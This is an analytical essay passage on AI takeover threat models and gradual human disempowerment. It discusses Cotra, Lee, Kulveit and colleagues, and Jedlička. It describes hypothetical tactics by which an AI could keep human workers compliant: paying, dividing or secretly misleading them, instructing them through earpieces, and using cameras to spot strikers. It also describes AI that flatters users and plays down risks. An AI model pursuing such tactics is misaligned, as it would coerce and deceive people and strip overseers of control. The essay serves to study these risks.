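How hard it would be for an AI to find workers depends on how many it needs and how skilled they must be. If it needs a thousand people and anyone will do, it has to pay, persuade or coerce only one person in eight million. If it needs a thousand engineers who understand a particular machine, and only 2,000 exist, it has to get half of them. If it needs 40 million people of any kind, it has to get one person in 200.

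Cotra guessed that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, but she said she didn't know the real number. She thinks it matters a great deal for predicting a takeover whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because an AI could coerce or win over a few thousand people more easily than millions. If AI needed only a few thousand people, the rest of humanity would lose the protection of being indispensable.

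The number of workers needed also depends on how many copies of the AI have to keep running. A tenth as many copies would need fewer power stations and chips, but still at least one of every essential kind of factory. The number is higher if it includes the farmers, doctors and water engineers who keep the other workers alive.

Lee didn't think the number of human workers needed could fall to thousands. Cotra was imagining millions of robots doing most of the work and people doing the rest, as in factories that are almost fully automated. Lee still disagreed, though he wasn't sure whether the number would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Besides work in mines and crawl spaces, he pointed to logging and climbing telephone poles. The AI couldn't gather all the workers for such scattered jobs in one area.

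A rough calculation shows how much the scattering matters. Suppose 100,000 sites run day and night, and robots do all but 1% of the work. That 1% comes to 168,000 hours a week, which 4,200 people could do working 40 hours each. But if somebody has to be at every site all the time, the AI needs 420,000 people, a hundred times as many, and they spend nearly all their time waiting.

That number could be lower. Many faults can wait a day, so one person could look after several sites. A person could also steer a robot in Chile from another continent, if the robot's body were good enough for the job. Lee's argument is most convincing for urgent work that today's robots physically can't do, such as getting into a narrow crawl space.

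He also expects people to keep the last 1% of many jobs because that will be cheaper. For example, a person might bring parts to a robot bolted to the floor and repair it, or unload a driverless lorry. Firms would then expand production with the same mixture of machines and people. Even with 99% of the work automated and each person a hundred times more productive, an industry would employ as many people as before if its output also grew a hundredfold.

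### Could the workers say no?

If AI depended on tens of millions of people, those people would have great power over it. They could refuse an order, go on strike or cut the electricity. A data centre with fuel for two days could keep running through a one-day strike at the power station, but not a two-week one.

Human rulers also depend on other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have extended education and political rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its security forces, and they can refuse orders or let others overthrow the government.

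People have also resisted machines before. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. The direct effect of these protests was often short-lived. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike partly over AI and won rules on its use. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

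But being needed doesn't always give people power. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the labour of enslaved people and still controlled them for generations. They used violence, kept enslaved people from organising and had the support of the state. An AI might also have gentler methods.

An AI system could divide the workers. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs in AI companies and their suppliers depend on the system's growth. They would defend it against those who have lost work or independence. A strike at the power stations would achieve little if loyalists kept the power on.

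An AI could also pay people for their work. People already cooperate through markets without being persuaded of anything. A quartz miner in North Carolina and a chip engineer in Taiwan help build the same AI systems, and neither has to approve of AI or know about the other. An AI that controlled the companies would only need these workers to keep coming to work. It wouldn't have to persuade or enslave them, which Heninger doubted it could do with so many scattered people.

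The workers might not know the purpose of their work. A worker given one instruction at a time could assemble part of a weapon and think it was part of a pump. Cotra suggests that AI systems might manipulate or coerce some people into building the infrastructure the systems need, perhaps in secret.

Instructing workers through an earpiece would also make strikers easier to replace. Engineers who keep a chip machine's settings in their heads can stop production by staying at home. If the AI knows the settings and the worker only turns the dials, a newcomer can take over the same afternoon. Each worker could lose most of their bargaining power even if the workforce stayed at tens of millions. The cameras would help the AI notice who was slowing down or talking about a strike.

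Finally, the strikers would rely on the systems they wanted to stop. The grid that powers the data centres also powers hospitals and water pumps, and an AI that ran the banks could stop the strikers' pay. Workers would need a way to cut off the AI without losing essentials such as clean water. Engineers could build in separate switches and backup supplies while people were still in charge.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues' paper, predicts that AI systems will eventually have "all the leverage" and be superhumanly persuasive. If so, the number of workers will matter little. But an AI that needs people to do physical work doesn't have all the leverage, and it would have to rely on persuasion to stop those people from using their own leverage.

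### Power that may not last

The workers' power could also be temporary. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that happened, workers would have the most bargaining power fairly late in the process, when they were well paid and might see little reason to strike.

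People who take instructions from an AI could also help train the robots that replace them. Robotics companies already buy recordings of people using their hands. Komando reported in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (2026) that a staffing app better known for supplying line cooks was paying people to wear a camera while they worked. Tens of millions of workers wearing cameras all day would produce far more footage.

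In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said she would expect very capable AI to try to automate physical work whether it had already taken over or people still controlled it. An AI that had taken over could have people build the robots that would replace them. How slowly machines learn from physical experience, and how well they last compared with living bodies, would affect how long this took. Workers who wanted to stop it would have to act quickly if it took a year or two, as Cotra thinks it might, but would have decades if Lee's median of fifty years is right. An AI that wanted to win them over would also have decades to do so.

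### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually hand control to AI, even if no AI system sought power and AI never made a sudden leap in ability.

They start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of that income. Firms therefore need people as both workers and customers.

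If AI did most of the work, that dependence would weaken. People would earn less, so firms would have less reason to make what people want. Strikes would lose force because AI could do the strikers' work. Governments that taxed AI companies would depend less on their citizens, much as some oil states do today. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but they would have less money and influence.

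Competition would keep firms and governments relying on AI. A firm that checked every decision its AI made would lose business to one that didn't, and governments would fear falling behind their rivals. Obvious remedies could create other problems. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, people would rely on it for money at the same time as it stopped needing them.

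The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in how the economy develops. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains people rely on.

If the doubts about robots are correct, absolute disempowerment becomes less likely. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace both human work and human thought, but an economy that still needed manual workers would have to keep them fed, housed and reasonably healthy. Relative disempowerment could still happen. People could dig the mines and mend the cables while AI systems chose the investments, drafted the laws and decided whom to hire, since those decisions don't require robots.

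*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that the paper's most convincing scenarios either need misaligned AI (AI that doesn't pursue what people want) or leave power with a small group of people. Some people would still own companies and land when wages disappeared, and well-aligned AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give people the money. Honest AI advisers could also warn the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies that they were losing control, and there would be few enough leaders to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that if developers had solved alignment, everyone losing power would be about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

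This objection bears on whether AI would dominate the resulting world. If fifty people owned the AI systems and told them what to do, people would still be making the decisions, however bad that was for everyone else.

But formal power can become empty. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends it. The owners of an AI company might similarly approve every decision without understanding any of them. The monarchy's history also gives the critic some support, however. People who notice that they are losing power tend to fight for it, and kings didn't lose theirs smoothly. Charles I was executed in 1649 after a civil war with Parliament, and James II lost his throne in 1688.

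The same notes describe a case in which even the owners lose control. About twenty leading AI companies compete, and several blocs of countries develop their own systems. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, so companies sell more of it. Those who insist on honest AI use AI less, start fewer companies, and hold a shrinking share of wealth. The critic finds this more convincing than expected but still less worrying than AI that actively seeks power.

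Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include the pressures that speed up the loss of control but leave out those that slow it down, such as protest, strikes and political conflict. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, because their laws and institutions differ. This makes a smooth, worldwide loss of control less likely. But resistance might still fail, and his own account of AI-loyalists gives a reason why.

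### Where the physical doubts still apply

Slow learning and fragile machines still count fully against the claim that AI could carry on without people. They count less against the claim that AI could destroy humanity, because only an AI with long-term plans would have a reason to wait until it could survive without people.

Machines' slow physical learning and the durability of living bodies hardly count against the claim that AI could control the world while people go on living and working in it. They would affect how such an AI treated its workers and how fast its industry grew. After the tenfold gain that Forethought expects from AI-directed workers, growth would be slower if people still had to do part of every job. If robots stayed clumsy and unreliable for fifty years, the AI would have a reason to keep people alive and healthy all that time, but not to let them make the decisions.
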